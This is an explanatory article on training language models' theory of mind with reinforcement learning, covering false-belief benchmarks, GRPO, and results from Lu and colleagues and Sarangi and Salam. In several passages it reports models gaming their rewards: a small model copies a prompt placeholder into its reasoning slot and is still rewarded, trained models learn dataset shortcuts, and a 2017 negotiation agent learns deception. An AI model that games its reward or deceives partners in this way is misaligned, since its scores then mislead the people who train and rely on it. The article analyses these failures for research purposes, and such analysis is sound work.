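# Reinforcement learning for social reasoning and social interaction in language models

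## Theory of mind and how reinforcement learning trains a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to predict what they will do. People rely on it when they keep a secret or guess how low a seller will go. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, generate text one word or word fragment at a time. Researchers have tried to strengthen the models' theory of mind with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and then adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

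In some experiments, the model answers questions about what the characters in a short story believe. In others, it talks with a partner, usually another language model, while pursuing a goal the partner cannot see, or it plays a game in which some players hide which side they are on. In all of this work, a rising score may mean that the model has become better at tracking others' mental states, or that it has learned a pattern in the stories or a weakness of the scorer. Most published experiments use open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

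### False beliefs and beliefs about beliefs

Psychologists test theory of mind with stories about someone who has a false belief. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the best-known version in 1985, adapting an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. In it, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves it to her own box. The test question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

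The right answer is the basket, although the marble is in the box. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble is and ignored what Sally believes. In the 1985 study, 23 of the 27 children without a diagnosis passed, compared with 4 of the 20 autistic children. Children under four mostly fail. The test works only because Sally's belief differs from reality. If Anne had left the marble alone, "the basket" would be correct but would show nothing, since a child who ignored Sally altogether would give the same answer. The strongest language models now pass the classic task routinely, but researchers disagree about whether they reason about beliefs or exploit patterns in the text.

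The order of a belief question is the number of minds nested in it. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" is second order. In the original story, both questions have the same answer. The answers differ if Sally watches through the window, unnoticed, while Anne moves the marble. Sally then thinks the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally thinks it is in the basket.

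The nesting can go deeper. The dataset Hi-ToM, which He, Wu and colleagues (2023) presented in *HI-TOM*, pairs every story with five questions, from order zero (where the object really is) to order four. One of its stories, without the distracting sentences and the conversation at the end, runs like this. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop, where a pear lies in a red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte leaves, and then Benjamin. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella, now alone, puts it back in the red treasure chest and goes out too. Questions of every order follow from the dataset's template, which adds one person at a time:

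| Order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the pear really? | red treasure chest |
| 1 | Where does Isabella think the pear is? | red treasure chest |
| 2 | Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks the pear is? | blue crate |
| 3 | Where does Benjamin think Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is? | blue suitcase |
| 4 | Where does Charlotte think Benjamin thinks Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is? | blue suitcase |

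The second-order answer follows from the fact that Aiden put the pear in the crate while Isabella was watching and doesn't know what she did after he left. The fourth-order answer follows from the fact that Charlotte left when the pear was in the suitcase and everyone named in the question had seen it go there. This kind of reasoning, called structured belief tracking, records who saw what and derives each belief from that record.

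A cruder method also fills in the four belief rows correctly. It takes whichever person named in the question left the room first and answers with the place where the pear was at that moment. This is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on a dataset without representing anyone's mental state. It would give wrong answers if somebody peeked through a window, but in a story this plain, the answers alone don't reveal which method produced them.

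### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output given a prompt. Training repeats one cycle many times. The experiment in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a simple example.

The cycle starts with a prompt, here a story and a question about it, for which the policy samples several outputs. Because the model draws each word from a probability distribution, the outputs differ, and some end in the right answer while others don't. Each output consists of a reasoning trace (whatever the model writes before it answers) and an answer. Next, a short program computes a reward for each output. In this experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, with 1 point added for following the prescribed layout or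 subtracted for breaking it. A correct answer in the right layout scored 3, a wrong answer in the right layout −1, and a badly laid out output −3. Finally, an update changes the parameters slightly to make the better outputs more probable and the worse ones less so. Lu and colleagues took 8 questions at a time, with 16 outputs for each, and ran 800 updates.

No one shows the model examples of good reasoning. If careful belief tracking emerges, it is because the model sometimes produced it by chance and the texts that contained it tended to score well.

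The update needs a standard for "better". Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes that standard from the other outputs for the same prompt. If the group has G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Take eight sampled answers, three of them right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ 1.29, and each wrong answer one of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The update multiplies every advantage by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one and changes the parameters so as to raise the average of these products.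 For a right answer that means a higher probability, for a wrong answer a lower one.

Rewarding right and wrong answers with 3 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 gives the same advantages, 1.29 and −0.77, because the formula removes the scale of the reward. A right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are right. Its advantage is about 2.65 if it is the only right answer of eight, and 0.38 if seven are right. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the group contributes nothing to learning apart from a term that holds the model near its starting point. The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

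Training on belief questions can start even with a very weak model, because the model will sometimes guess the right answer. A Hi-ToM question has 15 answer options, and *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) puts the accuracy of blind guessing at about 6.7%. At that rate, a group of 16 guesses contains at least one right answer about two times in three. Some of what training reinforces at first is therefore luck. The basic version of GRPO also gives every word of an output the same advantage, so a muddled reasoning trace that happens to end in the right answer is reinforced as strongly as a careful one.

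Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends, compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used a value function to predict the reward still to come. An action counts as good when the reward that follows it exceeds the prediction. With language models, the value function is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this prediction as inherently hard when the only reward arrives at the end of a long text.

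Both methods also limit the size of each step. With the setting Schulman and colleagues suggest, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it reaches 1.2 times its value before the update. GRPO adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given outputs, here usually the correct answers, without sampling outputs or using rewards. The target is often only the answer, in which case training does not encourage the model to write out any reasoning. This makes supervised fine-tuning a useful control. If it matches reinforcement learning on a test, the test evidently did not require the written reasoning that reinforcement learning is supposed to bring out.

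### Where the reward comes from

The training loop is the same whatever produces the score, so much of what a model learns depends on where the score comes from. Research on social reasoning uses three sources: an answer key, a rating of a conversation by a judge or by the conversation partner, and the result of a game.

An answer key gives a verifiable reward, a score that a fixed rule computes without anyone's judgement. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function gives a fixed reward for a correct output and none otherwise. Keys for belief stories are easy to produce, because the script that writes a Hi-ToM story also tracks what every character did and derives the answers from that. The check shows only that the final answer matches the key, not how the model reached it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic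 AI* (2026) says the one remaining failure of verifiable rewards is that a model may find outputs that pass the check without being correct. The danger is greater with belief questions than with competition mathematics, where a guess is rarely right.

The answer key also depends on assumptions about people. Hi-ToM characters sometimes lie to one another after leaving the room, so He and colleagues needed a rule for who believes whom. They assume that a listener believes a speaker who left the room after the listener did, since the speaker may have more recent information. In the workshop story, Aiden falsely announces that the pear is in a blue drawer. Under the rule, Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin believe him and Isabella does not. A real person in Benjamin's position might well distrust Aiden, but a model that allowed for this would lose points.

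Many social questions have no answer key. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer. Questions about whether an apology was tactful or whether a compromise left both sides content fit this description.

For such cases researchers use a judge, a language model that reads a conversation and scores it. In SOTOPIA, an environment of simulated conversations, the judge rates how fully an agent achieved its private goal on a scale from 0 to 10. In some experiments, the agent's conversation partner gives the rating instead. Ratings can be used in far more social situations than an answer key can, but each rating is only one judge's opinion under a particular set of instructions. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares the two training objectives. Training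 with an answer key maximizes how often the output matches the known answer, while training with a reward model (a model trained to predict a score, in this case from human preferences) maximizes the average predicted score. Maximizing that score is the same as pleasing people only as long as the predictions are accurate.

Training may cause them to stop holding. DeepSeek encountered this problem in a setting unrelated to social goals. The last stage of reinforcement learning for its model ran for 1,700 steps, and the company used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports, more steps with them could lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A partner's rating carries the same risk, and also the risk that what persuades the partner, which is usually a language model too, may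 not persuade a person.

Training only on questions with an answer key avoids the need for ratings, but evidence from other fields suggests that the skill may not spread to conversation. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open models trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics did worse than ordinary instruction-following models on WildBench, a test made of varied requests from real users. Mathematics differs greatly from reasoning about beliefs, though, so this result does not establish what training on belief questions would do.

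The result of a game has some advantages of both. The players talk freely, but the rules determine who has won, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists wins and losses among the verifiable outcomes, alongside mathematics and code. Bargaining for points works the same way. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, adding up to 10, and its reward was the total value of what it got. If the two failed to agree, or reported different deals, both got nothing. An agent that valued the book at 4, each of two hats at 3 and the balls at 0 would score 7 for getting the book and one hat.

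Such a conversation can be scored without a judge, but the score doesn't show why the agent did well. The agent may have worked out what the other side wanted, or the other side may have given in easily. In a hidden-role game, a player can win because of good teammates or a lucky deal of the roles. A winning lie also gets the same reward as a shrewd inference that wins. The result comes only once, after many utterances, and doesn't show which of them mattered. Deciding how much each utterance contributed is the problem of credit assignment, which end-of-conversation ratings also raise.

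### From negotiation to mathematics

Researchers were rewarding systems for what they achieved in conversation before today's language models existed. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, trained small neural networks to imitate human negotiators, using 5,808 dialogues. They then had one network bargain with a frozen imitator and reinforced what led to good deals. They froze the partner because the language drifted away from human English when both sides learned. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against the imitator and 4.3 against people, and it learned some deception. The current wave of work followed a success in mathematics. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* reported on a model that had learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone, for correct answers and a proper layout, with no human examples of reasoning to copy. During training, its accuracy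 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its reasoning traces grew longer and came to include checks and second attempts. The researchers were optimistic about any task with an effective verifier. Stories like Sally's have such a verifier, and the same algorithm runs on them unchanged. But predicting people takes context and unstated common sense, while proofs and programs follow formal rules, and in 2025 Lu and colleagues still described it as an open question whether the method would carry over to social reasoning.

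## Rewarding correct answers to questions about beliefs

The simplest way to train a model on theory of mind is to ask it questions about beliefs and reward correct answers. Lu and colleagues did this with five small models in 2025. Average accuracy on Hi-ToM roughly doubled, and accuracy on questions of a higher order than any in training more than tripled. But the smaller of these models nearly stopped writing out their reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning on answers alone scored about as well. The researchers first titled their paper *ToM-RL: Reinforcement Learning Unlocks Theory of Mind in Small LLMs* and later changed this to the more doubtful title given above.

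### The questions and the reward

Lu and colleagues used the Hi-ToM script to generate 3,000 new questions, 600 for each order from zero to four. They kept all 600 fourth-order questions for testing and split the remaining 2,400 into 2,000 for training and 400 for validation.

Lu and colleagues added 1,200 training questions from ExploreToM, a dataset by Melanie Sclar and colleagues. A search program builds the dataset's stories from simple actions, looking for stories that a given language model answers questions about incorrectly. The questions go no higher than second order, but the characters can do things that Hi-ToM characters can't, such as watching in secret. In one story, Brody moves a typewriter into a cardboard box while Lucas secretly watches. Lu and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions because, in early trials, their lopsided answers kept models from learning to reason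 correctly. The full training set had 3,200 questions on 900 stories.

The reward, described above, gave a correct answer twice as much weight as a correct layout. The layout was correct if the reasoning appeared between one pair of markers and the answer between another. A text-matching program checked whether the answer contained the correct word or phrase.

This scheme closely follows *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The exact point values probably matter little. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for layout and 1 for the answer in similar experiments and found that the scale made no significant difference.

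The training prompt included two of Hi-ToM's four written assumptions about its characters: that they see everything that happens in a room until they leave it, and that they can infer the beliefs only of characters they have shared a room or talked with. It omitted the assumptions that characters tend to lie and that they trust whoever left the room later. A model could learn those two only from the rewards, so part of what it learned was the dataset's own convention about trust. Not knowing that convention doesn't explain the low scores before training, though, because giving the untrained models the assumptions didn't raise their scores and sometimes lowered them.

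All five models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Four have 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion (B) parameters, and the fifth, 7B-1M, is a version of the 7B model built for very long inputs. Lu and colleagues trained each model with GRPO, going through the training questions twice and sampling 16 outputs per question, for a total of 102,400 outputs per model. Training 7B-1M took about 12 hours on four graphics processors. They chose Qwen partly because earlier research suggested that its models already have reasoning habits that reinforcement learning can build on. Other model families may respond differently.

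### Accuracy before and after training

The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. The Hi-ToM column covers the 600 published questions of all orders, and the next column covers the 600 new fourth-order questions. ToMi is an older dataset of first- and second-order questions that was not used in training.

| Model | Hi-ToM | Fourth-order questions | ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
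| 0.5B | 30.33% → 70.83% | 23.83% → 85.83% | 29.38% → 54.25% |
| 1.5B | 40.67% → 79.17% | 25.17% → 89.33% | 54.12% → 75.89% |
| 3B | 39.17% → 81.17% | 27.50% → 88.17% | 47.78% → 80.18% |
| 7B | 52.17% → 83.33% | 28.83% → 82.83% | 54.65% → 73.99% |
| 7B-1M | 40.67% → 84.50% | 17.83% → 94.50% | 54.85% → 81.08% |

On the fourth-order questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far larger model and one of the strongest of 2024, scored 46.17%, almost 40 points below even the trained 0.5B model. The 7B-1M model's 84.50% on Hi-ToM would still be a good score today. In September 2026, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 80.3% for GPT-6 Sol and 79.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, with prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning but without extended thinking mode.

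The scores before training are less reliable than the scores after training. The untrained 7B-1M model did worse on fourth-order questions than the untrained 0.5B model, which suggests that something other than skill at reasoning about beliefs lowered its score. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports 40.7% on Hi-ToM for the untrained 7B model, compared with 52.17% here, under a different scoring procedure. The fourth-order gains, which range from 54 to 77 points, are still far larger than differences of that size.

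The gains are harder to interpret. After training, model size made little difference to fourth-order accuracy, and the 0.5B model did slightly better than the ordinary 7B. Four of the five models also scored higher on fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, even though most Hi-ToM questions are lower-order. If the models were reasoning through each person's beliefs in turn, fourth-order questions should have been the hardest.

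You et al. offer an explanation based on a question's "effective order", the number of different events it depends on. In the workshop story without its closing conversation, every layer of the fourth-order question (what Charlotte believes, what Charlotte thinks Benjamin believes, and so on) depends only on Emma moving the pear to the blue suitcase. The question therefore has an effective order of one, even though it names four minds.

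You et al. found that only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in the published Hi-ToM depend on four different events. For 85% of the 120, the right answer matches either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question that leaves off the last name or names. Lu et al.'s fourth-order test came from the same script, so it probably has the same weakness. Passing it shows that a model can handle longer questions than it saw in training, but is much weaker evidence that the model can handle another layer of belief. You et al. also wrote questions in which each layer depends on a different event. On these, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy, again with step-by-step prompting, fell from 94% at first order to 42% at fourth.

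Hi-ToM's published answer key also has faults. The dataset includes every question twice, with two kinds of prompt, and for 138 of the 600 questions the key lists different answers for the two copies. Small differences between models' scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on two versions of ExploreToM stories, a plain list of events and a retelling in which a language model had added scenery and atmosphere. Training raised the models' average score from 51.9% to 92.2% on the plain version and from 47.0% to 74.7% on the retelling. The gap between the versions grew from about 5 points to more than 17, so at least part of the improvement depended on the plain style of the training stories.

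### Reasoning collapse

Lu and colleagues examined response length for signs of how the models were getting their answers. In earlier experiments with rule-based rewards, reasoning traces had grown longer as accuracy improved. In this study, the three smaller models' responses became shorter. The 1.5B model's responses shortened by 88.4% while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. The researchers call this reasoning collapse. The 7B-1M model's responses stayed about the same length throughout, and the ordinary 7B model's grew for about 300 updates and then shortened again.

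One of their examples shows what was left. Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves, and then Benjamin leaves. Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves. William puts it back in the red envelope and leaves. Later, Benjamin tells Ella in private that the tomato is in the blue bathtub. Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is? The answer is the red envelope, because Gracie and William know that Ella left while the tomato was there and don't know about the private conversation.

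The trained models responded as follows:

| Model | Reasoning trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7B-1M | Follows the moves and exits in order and notes that the private remark doesn't change what the others believe | Right |
| 3B | Wrongly puts the tomato in the red envelope when Benjamin last saw it, then drops Benjamin from the chain | Right |
| 1.5B | One sentence, which skips William and Benjamin | Wrong |
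| 0.5B | The words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt | Right |

The 0.5B model had copied the placeholder from its instructions into the space for reasoning. The output still earned the reward because the markers were in place and the answer was correct. Xie and colleagues had seen the same behavior with their logic puzzles. They listed it as reward hacking and tightened the format rule until it required actual reasoning.

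Even the 7B-1M trace attaches the whole chain of names in its last sentence instead of working through the nested belief one person at a time. It first works out what Ella saw before she left and checks that later events would not have changed anyone's view of that. This is a sensible way to solve this problem, and it keeps track of who saw what, but it would not be enough if each person in the chain had a different idea of what the next one believed.

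The way GRPO works can explain collapse. If short outputs are correct as often as long ones, they get the same reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve longer reasoning. The version of GRPO that Lu and colleagues used may even favor brevity among correct outputs, because it divides each output's contribution to the update by its length. Suppose two correct outputs, one 20 words long and the other 200, both have an advantage of 0.38. Each word in the short output then has a weight of 0.019 in the update, compared with 0.0019 for each word in the long one.

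The formula can't fully explain the short outputs, since DeepSeek's traces grew longer under GRPO. The task must also let short outputs succeed. In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues started from the same 7B-1M model and used almost the same reward, but a different learning algorithm, so the comparison isn't exact. On their puzzles, responses grew from about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) to about 2,000 in the first 1,000 updates, and accuracy eventually rose from 19% to 89%. A puzzle with seven suspects forces a solver to try out combinations and backtrack, which the belief questions apparently didn't. Lu and colleagues saw the 7B model stop to recheck its work during training, but it no longer did so by the end.

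Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the traces from 0 to 10 for logical coherence and for agreement with the story. Training raised the 7B-1M model's grades from 5.6 to 6.9 on coherence and from 4.7 to 7.5 on agreement. The 3B model's grades rose from 4.7 to 6.2 on coherence and from 3.8 to 5.7 on agreement. These gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 was given the correct answer along with each trace. A trace that reaches the correct answer may look more coherent than it is, and many more traces reached it after training. Comparing models is more informative. DeepSeek-v3 got the best grades, 8.6 and 7.9, but answered only 58.67% of the fourth-order questions correctly. The trained 3B model answered 88.17% correctly, though its traces got much lower grades.

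The same split appears on ToMi. In one story, Ava leaves the room while a pumpkin is in a basket, and Emily then moves the pumpkin to a bottle. The question is where Emily thinks Ava will look for it. The 3B model correctly answered "basket", but based this on the false premise that nobody had moved the pumpkin. The 7B-1M model reconstructed the events in the wrong order and answered "bottle".

### Passing the traces to another model

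Lu and colleagues also tested whether the traces contained anything useful. They gave GPT-4o-mini the fourth-order stories and questions, together with the traces that the trained 7B-1M model had written. GPT-4o-mini answered 30.5% of the questions correctly on its own and 91.83% with the traces, close to the 7B-1M model's 94.50%. A trace usually ends by stating its conclusion, which GPT-4o-mini could have copied, so the researchers repeated the test with the final summary removed. Accuracy was still 77.33%, so about three quarters of the gain remained.

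This rules out the idea that the 7B-1M traces were filler like the 0.5B model's. It doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini followed an argument about beliefs, because the answer often appears before the conclusion. In the tomato example, the statement that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope appears early in the trace, so it remains after the last sentence is cut. Removing the answer without removing some of the reasoning would be difficult, since Ella's belief is both a step in the reasoning and the answer to the question.

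In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models longer and longer portions of another model's trace on competition mathematics. When the receiving model had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. This suggests that a model can either copy the answer from a borrowed trace or use the trace to work out the answer itself. GPT-4o-mini was told to think step by step, so it could have done either here.

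Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, used a stricter control, in which a language model removed every explicit statement of the answer from a trace before it was passed on. On medical calculations, sharing a trace still raised the rate at which different models agreed from 25% to as much as 66%, but some of that agreement was on wrong answers. When they trained a 1.5B model with GRPO, its traces made other models agree much more often but no more accurate. A trace that changes another model's answer is therefore not necessarily sound. In Lu and colleagues' test, the receiving model became far more accurate, which is better evidence that the traces were sound, but they came from a model that was right 94.50% of the time, so any hint of its answer would have helped.

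### Training on the answers alone

The most revealing comparison leaves reasoning out altogether. Lu and colleagues also gave the same five models supervised fine-tuning on the bare answers. Averaged over the five models, with all 3,200 questions in the supervised training, the results are:

| Test | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 40.6% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
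| Fourth-order questions | 24.6% | 88.1% | 90.9% |
| ToMi | 48.2% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| ExploreToM, plain stories | 51.9% | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| ExploreToM, retold stories | 47.0% | 74.7% | 74.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning scored higher than reinforcement learning on four tests and matched it on the fifth. The margins are too small to call it the better method, especially since its results were erratic. The 7B-1M model scored 80.5% on Hi-ToM after supervised training on 800 questions, 68.0% after 1,600 and 86.5% after 3,200. But reinforcement learning had no visible advantage in accuracy, even on the fourth-order questions and on ToMi, where one might have expected practice in reasoning to help. Zhong and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a 7B model on ExploreToM. It scored 95.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 94.3% with reinforcement learning and written reasoning.

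Reinforcement learning did have one clear advantage over supervised fine-tuning, in that it largely preserved the models' ability to do arithmetic. Lu and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Scores fell by only 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points after reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning severely reduced them. The 1.5B model still solved 67.48% of the problems, compared with 70.28% before, even though reinforcement learning had cut its responses to belief questions to almost nothing.

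Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues could predict how much a model forgot from how far its outputs on the new task differed from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning keeps this difference small because it can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward text it would almost never have written. In a small image-classification experiment, they used supervised fine-tuning to train a second model on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning. The second model forgot no more than the first, so the amount of forgetting depended on the training data rather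 than the algorithm. An answer consisting only of "red envelope" is very unlike what a chat model normally writes when asked to solve a problem, and a model that has learned to answer without working through the problem will do badly at arithmetic that takes several steps.

The comparison shows that a model can pass the belief tests without writing down any reasoning. The model may still keep track of who saw what in its internal computations and output only the result, much as an adult answers the question about Sally without talking it through. Or it may have learned a shortcut, such as the simple rule Zhong and colleagues found, which gets 99% of Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions right. Accuracy on this dataset can't separate the two explanations, and neither can a trace written by a different model.

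The result also does not mean that reasoning is useless for understanding people. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length have no consistent advantage on theory-of-mind tasks and that long deliberation can make them worse. But computer-generated stories about objects in containers are a narrow sample of social life, and Lu and colleagues did not test their models in conversation with anyone. Tests built differently from the training data are a better way to tell a general skill from a shortcut. ToMi is one such test, though its stories are also about objects that change places. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) looked beyond such stories and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

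## Whether the gains carry over to new tests

A test can differ from the training questions in four ways. It can involve more levels of nested mental states (order), require a different form of answer (format), describe the same kind of events in different prose (story style), or come from another dataset, with its own stories, questions and labeling rules. A model may handle one of these changes but not another. Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam tested order, format and dataset in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. Their model's gains carried over to higher-order questions, but not to a new format or a new dataset.

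### Seven training mixtures

Sarangi and Salam started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as Lu and colleagues' ordinary 7B. They took 900 training questions each from Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. For ExploreToM, they used the stories that had been retold in natural prose. FANToM consists of conversations that characters join and leave, so each character hears only part of what is said. Its training questions offered two possible answers. Sarangi and Salam trained seven models, one on each possible combination of the three datasets.

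A correct answer earned 1 point, and a correct layout earned 0.1. The learning algorithm, REINFORCE++, works much like GRPO but compares each reward with rewards from the whole training batch instead of only those for the same prompt. Training consisted of ten passes through the questions.

The models then took 12 tests, seven of them on material that none had trained on: Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, two FANToM tasks that ask for a list of characters, and four tasks from OpenToM. In OpenToM's stories, which were written by a language model, someone also moves an object, but the stories read like short fiction. Some of the questions ask where a character thinks the object is. Others require a further inference, such as whether the character would think a container has become fuller.

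The table gives accuracy on each dataset. The first row is the untrained model, prompted to reason before it answers.

| Training data | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 27.0% | 44.4% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 18.5% | 82.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 54.4% | 91.5% | 41.7% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 85.1% | 14.5% | 37.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
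| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5% | 93.0% | 71.7% | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 83.2% | 24.0% | 81.2% | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0% | 91.0% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 43.6% |
| All three | 81.1% | 92.0% | 81.2% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

### A new dataset

The model trained on all three datasets did about as well on each as the model trained on that dataset alone. A single 7B model learned all three skills, but they didn't combine into a more general skill. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. The test had 600 questions, so sampling error alone could move a score by about 4 points either way, and none of the seven scores is clearly different from the untrained model's.

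Training on one dataset could also lower the score on another. Accuracy on FANToM fell from 27.0% to 14.5% after training on ExploreToM, although both datasets test false beliefs.

Sarangi and Salam kept the version of each model that did best on validation questions, which might have favored versions that did well only on the training datasets. But stopping earlier would not have helped, because accuracy on unfamiliar datasets stayed flat throughout training while accuracy on the training datasets rose.

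In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues trained the same 7B model on OpenToM itself, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 46.5% to 85.9%. Their questions were easier, asking only whether a character thinks an object is still in its original place. Still, such a large gain suggests that the model in Sarangi and Salam's experiment lacked practice on this particular dataset, rather than being too small to handle it.

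A model may fail on a new test even if it didn't use a shortcut in training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), which is not about theory of mind, reports that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training task and still fall back on a brittle one when problems are harder and unfamiliar. A model could therefore track beliefs properly in Hi-ToM's stories but not in OpenToM's. It would lack a general skill in either case, but the remedy might be different.

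### The same conversations with a different question

Training on FANToM produced the sharpest contrast. Accuracy rose from 27.0% to 91.5% on the two-option questions but fell from 43.0% to 40.9% on the list questions, which ask which characters know a fact or could answer a question about it. Both types of question were about the same kind of conversation, and both depend on who was present when something was said.

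Lists are harder than single choices because one wrong name can make the whole answer wrong. But this can't explain the whole gap. A model that judged each of four characters correctly 91.5% of the time, with independent errors, would still get about 70% of its lists entirely right.

The model scored 27.0% before training, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. It was probably making a consistent mistake, such as assuming that absent characters knew what the others had said. Choosing the opposite option every time could have raised its score to as much as 73%. Sarangi and Salam mixed in factual questions and questions about true beliefs to discourage such shortcuts, but part of the improvement may still come from a change in which option the model prefers.

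The average for the list questions combines a gain on one type with a loss on the other. All four models with FANToM in their training data got better at listing who had access to a piece of information (from 38.0% to between 41.2% and 48.8%) but worse at listing who could answer a question (from 48.0% to between 34.8% and 46.8%). Training evidently changed how the models handled the conversations, but a better grasp of who knows what should have improved both scores.

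Format alone can affect scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did far better on Hi-ToM without the multiple-choice options. Some of the difficulty with list questions may therefore come from producing the answer rather than working out the beliefs. The choice of baseline also affects how large the gains look. The untrained model got only 29.6% of the list questions right without a prompt to reason. Against that baseline, every trained model would seem to have improved by more than 11 points, but prompting the untrained model to reason adds 13 points without any training.

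### The inverted difficulty curve

The gains carried over to a higher order, but in a suspicious pattern. Before training, the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM was 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order ones. After training on orders one to three, its accuracy rose with each order, from 73.3% to 77.5%, 86.7% and then 94.2% on the fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam then trained six more models on other selections of orders, using 900 questions for each.

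| Orders in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| 1 to 4 | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

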